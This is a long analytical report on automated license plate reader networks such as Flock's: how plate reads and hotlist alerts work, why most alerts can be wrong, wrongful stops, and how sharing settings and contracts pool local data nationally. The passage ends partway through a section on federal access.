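# License Plate Reader Networks as a Case Study in Governing Pooled Data and AI Search

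## What a license plate reader network is

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that turns a picture of a passing vehicle into a searchable record of its plate, the place and the time. A license plate reader network connects many of these cameras to shared databases, where police officers, often from different agencies, can look up where a vehicle has been. The technology originated in Britain in the 1970s, and American police adopted it in the 2000s. Since 2017, an Atlanta company, Flock Safety, has spread it to thousands of American towns by leasing cheap solar-powered cameras. Police use the networks to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects. Critics object that the same databases let officers reconstruct the movements of people who are not suspected of anything.

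### What the cameras record

A license plate reader typically pairs an infrared camera, which captures a legible image of the plate, with an ordinary camera that photographs the vehicle. Software converts the plate's characters into text. The system then stores the plate number, date, time and GPS position, and sometimes the vehicle's type and color, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). Each such record is called a *read*. Some readers are fixed to light poles, traffic lights and bridges, and others are mounted on police cars or private vehicles. Flock's software also records the vehicle's make, model and distinguishing details such as a bumper sticker, so a read can be useful even when nobody knows the plate number.

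Speed and red-light cameras exist to catch offenses and produce fines, and normally have no consequences for drivers who keep to the rules, but plate readers record everyone. The British police's data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025), says the national system stores a read for every vehicle that passes a camera, including vehicles of no interest to police at the time (ANPR, automatic number plate recognition, is the British name for the technology). The system plays no part in speed enforcement, even where the two kinds of camera share a site. Toll roads and some traffic-fine systems also use plate-reading software.

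Police use the reads in two ways, and the first is for alerts. The system checks each new read against a *hotlist*, a list of plates that police want to find, and notifies officers within moments of a match. The FBI supplies a national list drawn from its records of stolen cars, stolen plates and wanted people, and updates it twice a day. Police departments also keep local lists.

The other is the search. Reads that matched nothing stay in the database for a set time, the *retention period*, and an investigator can go back through them. When New York detectives were hunting a homicide suspect in 2011, they already knew his car, so they mapped where the city's readers had seen it. The map led them to an address near the victim's, where they found him. By December 2025 police could search without a plate number. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes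 how Providence police looked for the gunman who killed two people at Brown University. They had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but not the plate number. They searched 30 days of reads from more than 70 Flock cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month, got the plate, and learned that the car was a rental. Within a week of the shooting they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

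Alerts and searches raise very different privacy problems, as RAND, a nonprofit research institution, explained in *License Plate Readers for Law Enforcement* (2014). An alert concerns a plate that somebody has already linked to a possible offense, while a search runs through stored reads that mostly have nothing to do with any crime. Drawing on interviews with staff at seven police departments, RAND also found that a system's usefulness to police depended on how many other databases it could draw on and how long it kept its reads. The finding reflects what police staff valued, but it is hard to dispute. It also means that the obvious privacy protections, shorter retention and narrower access, make these systems less useful to police.

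### From the ring of steel to the subdivision

The first large deployment of plate readers was meant to counter terrorism. In the early 1990s, after attacks by the Provisional Irish Republican Army, the British authorities built a belt of surveillance cameras around London that became known as the ring of steel. In 1997 they added plate readers at its entrances to alert police when a vehicle of interest entered. From 2002, police in nine areas tested dedicated teams that stopped cars after a plate match. RAND credits that trial, Project Laser, with more than 46,000 arrests, and the Home Office decided to invest in a national data center because of its success.

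Britain therefore had a national pool of reads long before the United States had anything comparable. The Register's *Police have more than 10,000 ANPR cameras* (2010) put the intake at 10 to 14 million reads a day from 10,502 cameras. The police assessment now puts it at over 100 million a day, from 12,076 "camera sets" and 1,878 mobile cameras. Daily reads have grown at least sevenfold while the number of installations has grown by about a third, though the two camera counts may not match exactly, since a set can presumably hold more than one camera.

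The Border Patrol was the first agency in the United States to use license plate readers, starting in 1998. Police departments followed in the 2000s, mostly to catch car thieves, and bought the readers largely with federal and state grants. In a 2007 federal survey, 19 percent of the nearly 900 agencies that responded had them. By 2020, every police department serving more than a million residents had them, as did nearly 90 percent of the largest sheriffs' offices, but only about a fifth of all police departments did. The reads often stayed in the jurisdiction where officers collected them. RAND's *License Plate Readers Are an Important Police Tool* (2014) noted that police did not always have a way to share them between jurisdictions.

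Private companies were meanwhile building their own pools. Digital Recognition Network (DRN) got its reads from repossession agents, whose car-mounted cameras scan every plate they pass while they look for the cars of people behind on their loans. Its sister company, Vigilant Solutions, sold to police. According to early figures in PBS's coverage of an American Civil Liberties Union report, DRN was gathering data on up to 50 million cars a month, and Vigilant held more than 800 million records that over 2,000 law enforcement agencies used. By 2019 DRN alone had roughly 9 billion scans, according to Engadget's *Billions of license plate scans are part of a private surveillance database* (2019).

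A Vice reporter saw a single DRN lookup return photographs of a car outside its owner's house, elsewhere in the owner's city, and in another state on a family visit, each with a time and coordinates. Police can use DRN, but its main customers are businesses. On its sales page *Uncover Vehicle Stories*, DRN advertises more than 1,000 commercial customers, mainly lenders, insurers and repossession firms.

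Price limited the spread of fixed cameras. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new reader, compared with as little as $50 per camera for software that reads plates using existing cameras. Flock, founded in 2017, tried to lower the price with new hardware. Its cameras run on solar panels and send their images over the cellular network, so a town doesn't need a roadside power line or a server at the police station. Garrett Langley, the chief executive, was an electrical engineer in metro Atlanta who started the company after a string of local break-ins. Its first customers were homeowners' associations, which still made up more than 40 percent of the business after four years. Police contracts later came to dominate.

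### Who pays, who runs it, who searches

Under a typical Flock arrangement, the city or its police department pays an annual fee. Raleigh, North Carolina, pays about $75,000 a year, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Flock owns the cameras and runs the servers. The customer owns the data, by Flock's account, and chooses how long to keep it and which outside agencies may search it.

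When many agencies open their reads to one another, they create *pooled data*, records that many agencies gathered and that any participating agency can search as one collection. An officer in one state can search reads from cameras that a town in another state pays for, without asking anyone there. The town instead has an *audit log*, a record of who searched, when, what they searched for and the reason they gave.

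A city can own its data on paper while the company keeps broad rights to use it. In July 2026, the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department published an audit of the department's Flock contracts. Gioino reports that one agreement let the company use material "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion", and another let it train machine-learning software on anonymized footage. The audit also quoted a term under which Flock keeps all data for five years at no charge. That term may be less worrying than it sounds, since a police department might want free storage, but the broad right of use is harder to justify. These are one department's contracts and may not be typical. The department has since drafted language that would bar vendors from training AI on city data.

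Control over how long data is kept is also split between company policy and local contracts. Flock's standard retention period is 30 days. In August 2026 the company began recommending seven, with a feature that lets detectives preserve particular records for longer. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out to Gioino that the recommendation isn't binding, and that each city's contract sets the actual period, or state law where there is any. Virginia caps it at 21 days.

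In Britain, by contrast, the chief officers of the police forces share legal responsibility for the national system, under a single set of standards. Companies supply the software and storage, and police staff run the searches. The system keeps reads for a year, far longer than Flock's standard, but most users can search only the last 90 days, and they must give a reason for every search. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) finds that the United States has no dedicated federal framework for police use of readers, only general rules on investigations and a patchwork of state laws.

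### Suppliers and scale

The three most important companies in this market are Flock, Motorola Solutions and Axon. Flock runs the largest municipal network. Motorola Solutions, long a maker of police radios, entered the market by paying $445 million for the parent company of Vigilant and DRN, which gave it both a police database and a commercial one (Motorola Solutions, 2019). Its current police product offers fixed, quick-deploy and car-mounted readers, and the company advertises access to "billions of detections". Axon, best known for Tasers and body cameras, also sells plate readers. Smaller rivals include Genetec, Rekor and Leonardo, whose British arm supplies the software for the UK's national system.

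Flock says it operates in more than 6,000 communities and makes over 20 billion reads a month. *Flock Safety*, a company profile on the Governors Highway Safety Association's site, also gives figures of 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses. Gioino counts more than 5,000 communities in 49 states.

Based on an outside count of cameras, Flock's figure of 20 billion reads a month seems plausible. According to the Congressional Research Service, volunteers working with an advocacy organization had mapped over 137,000 plate readers across the country by the end of August 2026, more than 80 percent of them Flock's. That makes about 110,000 Flock cameras, which would each average roughly 6,000 reads a day, compared with about 7,000 per camera in the British system. Flock's total daily reads would be more than six times those of the British system, which the British police describe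 as possibly the largest of its type in the world.

The same number can be used to estimate how retention periods affect the amount of data stored. If every customer kept reads for 30 days, Flock's servers would hold about 20 billion of them at any moment; at seven days, they would hold fewer than 5 billion. The country has somewhat fewer than 300 million registered vehicles, so 30 days of reads would average around 70 per vehicle, but a car that commutes past several cameras accumulates far more than one that seldom leaves a rural county.

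Flock was valued at $8.3 billion in its last funding round, and drones, gunshot detectors and other products besides plate readers now bring in more than half of its new revenue. But dozens of cities have dropped its cameras, and the company called the past year its most challenging. It cut its staff by 18 percent in October 2026 and announced in December that it would lay off 28 percent of the remaining employees.

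### When the searcher is a machine

For most of this history, an officer searched by typing in a plate number, so officers' limited time restricted how much anyone could do with the reads. *AI agents* are now loosening that limit. These are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by choosing and using tools, such as database searches. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*. Suppose a detective asks an agent which vehicles were near both of two burglaries, and who owns them. The agent might search the reads around each address, compare the lists, and look up the registration of every vehicle that appears on both. This single request leads to several tool calls, some of which may return the names of people with no connection to either burglary. Flock is already testing a similar product with a small group of police partners.

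In *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology*, Goldsticker (2026), Flock's vice president for litigation, makes the legal case for the company's cameras. Goldsticker argues that plate readers make discrete observations of vehicles on public roads and cannot follow anyone continuously, and that retention limits, access controls and audit logs keep their use responsible. Bowman told Gioino that the systems have become so common that they can "essentially reconstruct your entire daily life". They disagree partly because Goldsticker's description fits a single read, while Bowman is talking about what many reads reveal when combined.

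Most existing rules also apply to one agency or one search at a time. A city decides how long to keep data from its own cameras, and an officer types a reason for each search. The question is what happens to those rules when thousands of agencies pool records that individually reveal little, and AI can search them all.

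## Reading plates and alerting police: how it works and how often it fails

Every alert and search starts with a photograph of a passing vehicle, so a mistake at that point affects whatever police do with the read. Mistakes can also come from an out-of-date list of wanted plates or from an officer who stops a car without looking at its plate.

### From photograph to alert

A fixed camera starts shooting when something moves into its view, and takes several frames with a very short exposure to get a sharp picture of the plate. It can read plates only in a small area. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, for testing language models on surveillance tasks, bases its cameras on the specification of a solar-powered reader. That reader can resolve a plate in a zone about 4.6 meters wide, roughly one lane, at a distance of about 20 meters, so it may miss a car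 in the next lane. In the simulation, each camera reads the rear plates of traffic going one way.

Flock's cameras send their pictures to the company's servers, where software identifies the characters on the plate, according to a handout from Flock Safety. The result is a best guess. *Modelling and Optimisation of Resource Usage in an IoT Enabled Smart Campus* (2021) describes a reader in an Australian campus car park that produced a string of characters, a country and state, and a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence in the whole plate. Somebody has to set the minimum score for accepting a read. A higher minimum lets fewer errors through but discards some correct reads, including reads of wanted cars. Flock Safety withholds low-confidence reads from its users, but it also warns in its policy that a read "may be incomplete or inaccurate".

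The software tends to confuse characters that look alike, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, and dirt or a plate frame makes this worse. It can also get the state wrong, which matters because two states can issue the same characters to different cars. Temporary plates also cause errors. In 2023, sheriff's deputies in Sedgwick County, Kansas, held a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one.

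Even a correctly read plate number may not identify the vehicle. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the public relations firm Red Banyan, points out that Rhode Island and Massachusetts put identical numbers on different types of plate, such as passenger and trailer plates. According to an Illinois police manual it cites, plate type does not affect a search of the FBI's list, so a wanted trailer could trigger an alert for an unrelated car with the same number.

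The same software also describes the vehicle, including details such as a roof rack or a broken taillight. The description can help an officer notice a misread plate, since a plate that belongs to a stolen motorcycle should not be on a minivan. The description alone can't identify a car, because many cars share a make and color.

The system then compares the plate with the hotlists. The FBI's list covers stolen cars, missing people, and suspected gang members or terrorists (EFF, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, 2026). Customers' own lists can extend beyond crime. For example, Flock's handout includes a sample alert for a suspended student entering a campus.

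A hotlist is reliable only if it is kept up to date, and the rules for deleting entries vary even within one city. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes three lists. California's state list keeps a stolen car's plate until the agency that entered it removes it. Entries on the county sheriff's list don't expire automatically, while the LAPD's own manual entries expire after three days.

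When a plate matches, an alert appears on an officer's computer. In Los Angeles, the alert doesn't immediately give the reason for the listing, so the officer has to look that up before deciding how to approach the car. Department policy requires officers to "attempt to verify" the record before a stop.

The police department in Roseville, a city near Sacramento, requires much more. A dispatcher must compare the photograph with the listed plate and call the agency that listed it to confirm that the car is still wanted. An officer who finds the car must then read the physical plate and repeat the number to the dispatcher. California law doesn't require any of these steps, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026).

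### Why most alerts can be wrong

A camera can read nearly every plate correctly and still produce mostly false alerts, because so few of the cars that pass it are wanted. Three quantities determine how many alerts are right:

- *h* is the share of passing cars that are on the hotlist;
- *r* is the chance that the system reads a listed plate correctly;
- *m* is the chance that it misreads an unlisted plate as a listed one.

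Correct alerts make up *hr* of all reads, and false alerts make up (1 − *h*)*m*. Therefore:

**share of alerts that are right = hr / (hr + (1 − h)m)**

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network makes 100,000 reads, 10 of them of listed cars. It reads a listed plate correctly nine times in ten and mistakes an unlisted plate for a listed one once in 5,000 reads. The network would then produce 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so only 9 of 29 alerts, or 31 percent, would be correct.

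Reading wanted plates more accurately would hardly help. If the system caught all 10 listed cars, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 33 percent. Halving the rate of false matches would raise it to 47 percent. Having ten times as many wanted cars on the road would raise it to 82 percent if the rate of false matches stayed the same, but that rate would also rise, because a misread plate could match more plates on a longer hotlist.

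Even a mediocre camera rarely misreads a plate as one on the list. If the system misread 7 percent of all plates, a false-match rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean that only one misread in 350 matched a listed plate. Misreads aren't random, though. Reading a 9 as an 8 usually gives another valid plate number, which somebody may have reported stolen.

The formula counts an alert as right when the plate matches the list, even if the listing is no longer valid. Outdated listings are a separate problem and, in some places, a bigger one.

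### What the counts show

Roseville's police reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. They found that 1,011 of them, or 71 percent, were misreads and 416 were correct. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. The software read a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the cameras also missed wanted cars.

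With the values of *h* and *r* in the example above, one false match in about 4,600 reads would be enough to produce Roseville's result, so the figure doesn't mean that the cameras misread 71 percent of plates. The police department says, correctly, that the percentage applies only to alerts and not to officers' searches, but misreads affect searches too. When a camera misreads a plate, the system records the car under the wrong number, so a search for the real plate misses it, and a search for the other plate puts the wrong car at the scene.

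Flock said Roseville was an unusual case because the city had asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends, and was using older hardware, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). Height, distance and age could plausibly make plates harder to read. The rear-facing view is a weaker explanation, since the City of San Diego (2025) also describes its Flock cameras, at 500 locations, as reading rear plates. Flock's product manager told Roseville that he was "writing code as we speak" to improve the system, which suggests that the software also had faults.

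Flock's published accuracy figures don't establish how often its cameras misread plates. The company has given figures from 93 to 99 percent at various times, but they seem to measure different things, and Flock has not published the method behind them. Red Banyan lists three: over 98 percent for capturing a plate at all, over 96 percent for reading characters, and over 97 percent for identifying the state. If the 96 percent applies to each character separately, as Red Banyan assumes, and errors are independent, a seven-character plate would be read correctly only about 75 percent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with Flock's claim that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates.

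Outside testing is scarce. In 2021 IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, found errors in 10 percent of the output of Flock's Falcon camera. Flock disputed the findings and stopped selling IPVM its products for testing. A Flock spokesperson later falsely told a Texas newspaper that IPVM had tested the cameras in an indoor lab, then retracted the statement. The test is now five years old and doesn't reliably measure current cameras. Yet in September 2025 a Flock representative told the city council of Coralville, Iowa, that plate recognition was "about 90%".

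In Los Angeles, the main known problem was old data. The inspector general examined August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read plates 210.6 million times. The findings on alerts come only from Axon cameras inside patrol cars, because only Axon's application records what officers did after an alert. Those cameras produced about 50,000 alerts for 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles. In another 161 cases, about a third of the 498 total, the camera had read the plate correctly and officers confirmed that it matched the list, but further investigation found that the car was not stolen.

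The audit's 161 cases are alerts, and it doesn't report how many ended in a stop, but 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* presents them all as stops of innocent people. The audit's data are also incomplete, since the application records "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing. The department blamed other agencies and owners for delays in clearing plates from the lists. This may well be true, and it would mean that the department acting on an alert often can't correct the record behind it.

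Oak Park, Illinois, had the same problem on a smaller scale. *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024) summarizes what the village's police oversight committee learned from 21 months with eight Flock cameras. The cameras scanned over 5 million plates, and police made 37 stops as a result. Of the 32 stops for stolen cars, 15 were mistakes caused by inaccurate records in the state's police database. The committee was arguing to end the contract, but its counts came from the police department's monthly reports.

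Alerts can be wrong because the camera misread the plate or because the match was stale. If a third of the 9 true matches in the illustrative example were stale, as in Los Angeles, only 6 of the 29 alerts would be for a car that police still wanted. This is only a rough guide, because it combines one city's figure with invented ones. A better camera could prevent most of the 23 bad alerts, since about 20 of them are misreads, but not the 3 stale ones.

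### When officers act on a bad alert

Police in Toledo, Ohio, pulled over Brandon Upchurch in April 2024 because a Flock camera had misread a 7 on his plate as a 2 and flagged his truck as stolen. An officer set a police dog on him as he was getting out, and it seriously injured his arm. Shortly after handcuffing him, the officers found that the camera had misread the plate and that he was the registered owner. He still spent several hours in jail and was charged with resisting arrest, though the charges were dismissed. His injuries left him unable to work as a forklift driver, so he lost his job, and then his home when he couldn't pay the rent. The officers could probably have prevented all of this by reading the plate themselves before the stop.

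Police in Jackson Township, Ohio, detained Michael Smith in March 2023 because his plate was on a hotlist. Cleveland police had listed it while searching for a missing juvenile. They had since found the juvenile at a local hospital and closed the case, but nobody took the plate off the list. The officers who stopped Smith didn't check whether the case was still open. The photograph matched the plate, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake, and the officers could have found it only by calling Cleveland.

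In 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number to compare, so they searched using Flock's vehicle descriptions. The system returned a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. The recorded time and place should have counted in the occupants' favor, but police took the car for the one they were looking for and arrested all three people in it. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

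A mistake in one department can also set off a stop far away. In June 2026 police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked the car journalist Joel Feder for days, then detained him and his wife in a store parking lot. A California police department had listed the plate on the Range Rover he was test-driving as stolen. According to Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the listing left out the plate's small digits, and the camera didn't register them either. Police in Nebraska pulled over another journalist in a Range Rover test car the same month.

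The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collects cases like these from news reports and court records. The institute is a legal group that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over their cameras. By July 2026 it had found 27 cases since 2018, and its list has since grown to 37. It attributed about a third of the original 27 to machine error and the rest to people who entered wrong data or misunderstood the system's output. In nearly two-thirds of those 27 cases, officers pointed guns at someone before they realized the mistake.

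The list can't show the rate of wrongful stops, because no agency counts them nationally and those that end calmly with an apology seldom make the news. This selective coverage may partly explain the high share of listed cases with drawn guns. But armed stops are also normal practice for this type of alert. In Los Angeles, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally involve drawn weapons and shouted commands, in 46 of the 68 alert-based stops that ended in arrests.

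In a brief supporting the residents in *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, the Innocence Project (2026) argues that officers skip a check that takes seconds because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. It cites a 2020 stop in Aurora, Colorado, in which police ordered Brittany Gilliam and her family out of their SUV at gunpoint and handcuffed them. The officers noticed only afterward that the alert was for a motorcycle with Montana plates, not an SUV with Colorado plates. The family received a $1.9 million settlement.

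The laboratory evidence for automation bias comes from other fields. Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that people reading mammograms detected 68 percent of cancers unaided, but only 52 percent when a computer aid had failed to mark them. Aurora's officers made the opposite mistake by acting on a false alert. The brief also cites research on that kind of error in aviation, medicine and military command, but no controlled experiment with police and plate readers. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for the Aurora stop, though poor training or haste could produce the same behavior.

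Roseville shows that a strict procedure can stop bad alerts from affecting drivers. Its staff also saw so many misreads that they learned to expect them, which may have helped. Officers whose alerts are usually right have less reason to doubt the next one, so a more accurate camera could make a required check more important even as it reduces false alerts.

### Where the cameras stand

A driver's chance of setting off a false alert also depends on how often they pass a camera. At the illustrative rate of one false match per 5,000 reads, a driver who passes 20 cameras a day would set off a false alert about every eight months on average, and one who passes two a day about every seven years. In practice, the risk falls mostly on people whose plates resemble a listed one.

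Camera locations are usually secret, but in November 2025 a federal judge unsealed the positions of 614 Flock cameras in Hampton Roads, the Virginia region that includes Norfolk. *Surveillance Inequality*, a preprint by Keener, Finn and Baird (2026), maps them against census data on race and poverty. Majority-Black census tracts had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones, and high-poverty areas had more than twice as many as low-poverty areas. Nine of the ten tracts with the most cameras were in Norfolk. Within the city, 72 percent of majority-Black tracts had at least one camera, compared with 52 percent of majority-white tracts. So the racial gap comes both from which neighborhoods have cameras and from how many they have.

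Police in the region say they place cameras based on crime. In WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026), Newport News police chief Steve Drew says the technology is expensive, so he has to put it where violence is more likely. Keener replied that crime data partly reflect where police already look, so using them to place cameras can reinforce old patterns. The preprint's analysis is descriptive and can't distinguish between these explanations, and it makes no claim about what the agencies intended. The drivers who pass through a tract also aren't all residents, although residents presumably pass its cameras more often than most people.

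Keener suspects that other American communities follow the same pattern. Los Angeles suggests that it isn't universal, because funding has strongly influenced where cameras go there. Two council districts paid for 139 of the 298 pole-mounted cameras available to the city's police, and a police foundation bought 49 of them with donations from homeowners' associations. Flock lent another 50 for Pacific Palisades, a wealthy neighborhood, after the January 2025 fire.

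Police stops may be uneven even where cameras are spread more evenly. In Oak Park, every driver and passenger whom police stopped because of a stale stolen-car record was Black, apart from one case in which the race was unknown. Fifteen stops are too few to establish a cause, and the committee acknowledged that the cameras themselves might be unbiased. Most of the stolen-car reports behind these stops came from other jurisdictions, whose records Oak Park police could not correct.

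## How local records become a national pool

A city has limited control over its own plate reads, since many of the people who search them work for departments it doesn't supervise. Software settings determine which departments can search the reads, and the contract with the company determines what else may happen to them. Federal agencies have also gained access to local reads in ways that surprised the cities that collected them.

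### The sharing settings

Each Flock customer has its own *network*, meaning its cameras and the reads they produce. A *sharing setting* is the software choice that decides which outside agencies can search it. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) studied these settings by requesting records from 48 law enforcement agencies in the state, 35 of which had responded with records by the time it published. According to UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a police department can keep its reads to itself or open them to:

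- named agencies, one at a time;
- agencies within a chosen distance;
- agencies in the same state;
- agencies across the country, through a feature called National Lookup.

With named sharing, someone at the department has to approve each agency. The wider settings give a whole category of agencies access at once, so an agency that joins the category later gets access without separate approval. An administrator turns on National Lookup by checking a single box.

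A department that wants to search other cities' reads in the national pool has to share its own. This gives police a strong reason to turn on sharing. Their detectives can immediately search reads from thousands more cameras, while local drivers, who probably don't know that the setting exists, lose privacy. A city that refuses loses a useful tool, and its refusal hardly shrinks the pool for everyone else.

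Suppose that 5,000 agencies, roughly the number of police customers Flock reports, all shared their records with one another. Approving each other by name would take 5,000 × 4,999 decisions, or about 25 million, while National Lookup takes 5,000 checked boxes. When one more agency joins, it can search all 5,000 networks, even though the agencies that run them never considered whether to give it access. Not every customer takes part, so the real numbers are smaller, but they grow in the same way. The number of Flock cameras is also growing quickly. UWCHR put it at more than 80,000 in October 2025, and by November 2026 it was above 120,000.

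The sharing report from the police department in Renton, a city near Seattle, listed 91 organizations that had opened their networks to it, but the department's audit log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. National Lookup is the most likely explanation, but the log gives only the number of networks searched, not their names. All but two of the agencies that UWCHR could check had searched more networks than their sharing reports listed.

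Some of those networks may be private. Stores, malls and neighborhood associations can open their reads to police, though Flock told its customers that these private groups can't search police reads in return. Yakima's police department had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them outside Washington. No other sharing report that UWCHR obtained listed businesses, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Yakima was unusual or the other reports were incomplete.

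### Who turned the settings on

In June 2025, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said of data sharing, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Some cities have since found that agencies they had never approved could access their license plate reads.

Police in Mountain View, California, discovered that about 250 agencies had unauthorized access to the city's reads. The department said it hadn't known that a statewide search setting was on. If so, either the setting was on from the start or somebody turned it on without telling the people responsible. Either way, the city hadn't made the local decision that Langley described. *Who Can See Your Plate Data?* (2026), from the anti-camera campaign site DeFlock The USA, uses the case to question whether cities control who sees their data.

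The experience of Ukiah, in northern California, suggests that police departments can limit sharing once they check who has access. About 250 agencies could search the city's license plate reads, according to its police. *Ukiah police cut off most agencies from license plate camera data* (Coryell, 2026) reports that the department cut the number to three. A reduction that large suggests that the department had not needed to give most of those agencies access.

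In Redwood City, misconfigured settings let unauthorized agencies search the city's license plate reads, and Flock employees searched them too. De Moraes (2026), in *Redwood City Police admit to improper street camera data sharing*, counts at least 99 such searches in two years. That is few for a network of this kind, but the mistake lasted long enough to show that nobody was regularly checking the settings against the city's policy.

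It is also unclear from the records UWCHR obtained whether Washington's cities had opted in to National Lookup. Police in Syracuse, New York, reportedly did opt in, which opened the city's reads to the Border Patrol.

A city that checks which agencies it shares data with can still get an unclear answer. Yakima's police produced two sharing reports dated May 19, 2025. The more detailed one listed the Border Patrol and Homeland Security Investigations, and showed that sharing began at 6:03 that evening. The other listed neither. Somebody may have run the shorter report earlier in the day, but a reader who had only that one would have concluded that Yakima shared nothing with either agency. By the end of August, neither agency was on the list.

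### Searching without cameras

This exchange depends on an agency having reads to offer, but at least eight law enforcement agencies in Arizona searched Flock's network without a paid contract for its cameras. Markovich (2026), in *Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock's National Database Through No-Cost Deals*, found more than 110,000 of their searches in about four years of audit logs. Some agencies had free agreements with Flock, and others gained access through another agency. Officials told Markovich that in some cases Flock had made the offer.

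The total is probably too low because Markovich used logs from Have I Been Flocked, a website that had collected them through public records requests and has logs from only a fraction of the agencies on the network. Markovich found the eight by checking every Arizona agency in the logs for a camera contract and then asking those without one how they had gained access.

Phoenix accounted for more than 100,000 of the searches. Its police chief signed a free agreement with Flock in June 2021 that never went before the City Council. An estimated 200 or more officers used it. That comes to roughly 500 searches each, or two or three a week over four years, so this was routine police work. The department already had plate readers from Motorola Solutions and access to that company's national search tool.

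A city spokesperson said Flock's cameras had helped police solve murders and missing persons cases, and identify suspects in the shooting of an officer. Phoenix got these benefits without installing any Flock cameras. But a council often learns about a surveillance system because it has to approve the spending. Phoenix's access was free, so there was no spending to approve, which removed one of the usual occasions for public debate. State senator Lauren Kuby called the agreements a "massive loophole".

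Free access makes commercial sense for Flock because each new searcher makes the network more useful to police and introduces another department to the product. But some of the agencies that search a town's reads offer nothing in return. The town cannot search those agencies' records and, unless it reads its audit log, may not know that they are searching its own.

### What the contracts settle

Flock responds to most worries about the pool by saying that customers own their data. Ownership should give a city the right to decide who uses its plate reads and to have them deleted, but how much control the city has in practice depends on the other terms of the contract.

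A city that grants a license to use its data as broad as the one in Los Angeles still owns the data, but it gives up much of the power an owner would normally have to refuse particular uses. If the license also covers training on anonymized footage, the city would struggle to find out what the company had done with that footage, since it can no longer be traced to a customer.

Disclosure to outsiders can mean that the company hands over reads itself or that one customer shares its reads with another through the company's system. Flock promises that it "will not share, sell, or access your data", and says its employees see customer data only in controlled circumstances for support or maintenance. It can keep the promise not to share even while thousands of agencies search a city's reads, because by its account the city shared them. A city that wants to limit who sees its reads therefore needs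 to restrict the sharing settings as well as the company's own conduct.

In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley and Yu (2026) argue that customers couldn't tell if Flock broke its promise. Data are easy to copy without leaving a trace, and the company that builds the software can give itself access that customers can't see. Stanley and Yu point out that Flock stores its data on Amazon's servers and manages the encryption keys through an Amazon service. Amazon could therefore technically decrypt the data, so the city also has to rely on Amazon's promise not to.

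Most of this criticism concerns what Flock and Amazon could do, and the paper does not show that either has secretly sold or copied plate reads. It does cite records from Dunwoody, Georgia, indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live video from customers' cameras. Redwood City later found that Flock employees had run searches its policy didn't allow. These cases give the ACLU's worry about staff access some basis in fact. The suggestion that a vendor might sell conclusions drawn from police data, such as a background-check score, is still speculation.

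Stanley and Yu would have police departments encrypt their data before uploading it and keep the only keys. The vendor could then store the data but not read it. They acknowledge that the vendor couldn't search the data either, and suggest that departments run search software on their own computers. This might work well for one city's reads, but a national search needs some system that can read thousands of cities' data at once, so the proposal would largely dismantle the pool. The ACLU may want that, since it also calls for an end to mass plate collection, but a police department would consider it a serious loss.

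Another weakness is that the company can change how the product works after a city has signed. In August 2025 Flock said it would put federal users in a separate category and exclude them from statewide and national searches. *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (Stoddard, 2026) reports that the company announced tighter rules and audit checks a year later. Both changes went in the direction privacy advocates wanted, but they also show that a company can redraw the sharing categories for all its customers with a software update, and a later update could loosen them. To prevent that, a contract would have to fix the categories or require the city's consent to any change.

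After leaving, a department might regret a term like Los Angeles's five years of free storage. Deleting everything on the company's servers would still leave copies elsewhere. UWCHR notes that each agency decides how long to keep the results of its searches. If a sheriff's office in another state saved a map of where a car had been, the city whose cameras recorded the car has no practical way to get the map back.

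Access can also outlast an agreement. Phoenix chose not to renew its free deal in the summer of 2026, but its officers' access didn't end automatically with the agreement, and they kept searching for months. The city blamed Flock for being slow to remove their access. That delay doesn't fully explain the searches, because the officers could have stopped at any time.

### How federal agencies reached local reads

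UWCHR divides federal access into three types. In "front door" access, a local agency shares directly with a federal one. "Back door" access is access that the local agency never explicitly authorized. In "side door" access, a local officer runs a search for a federal colleague.

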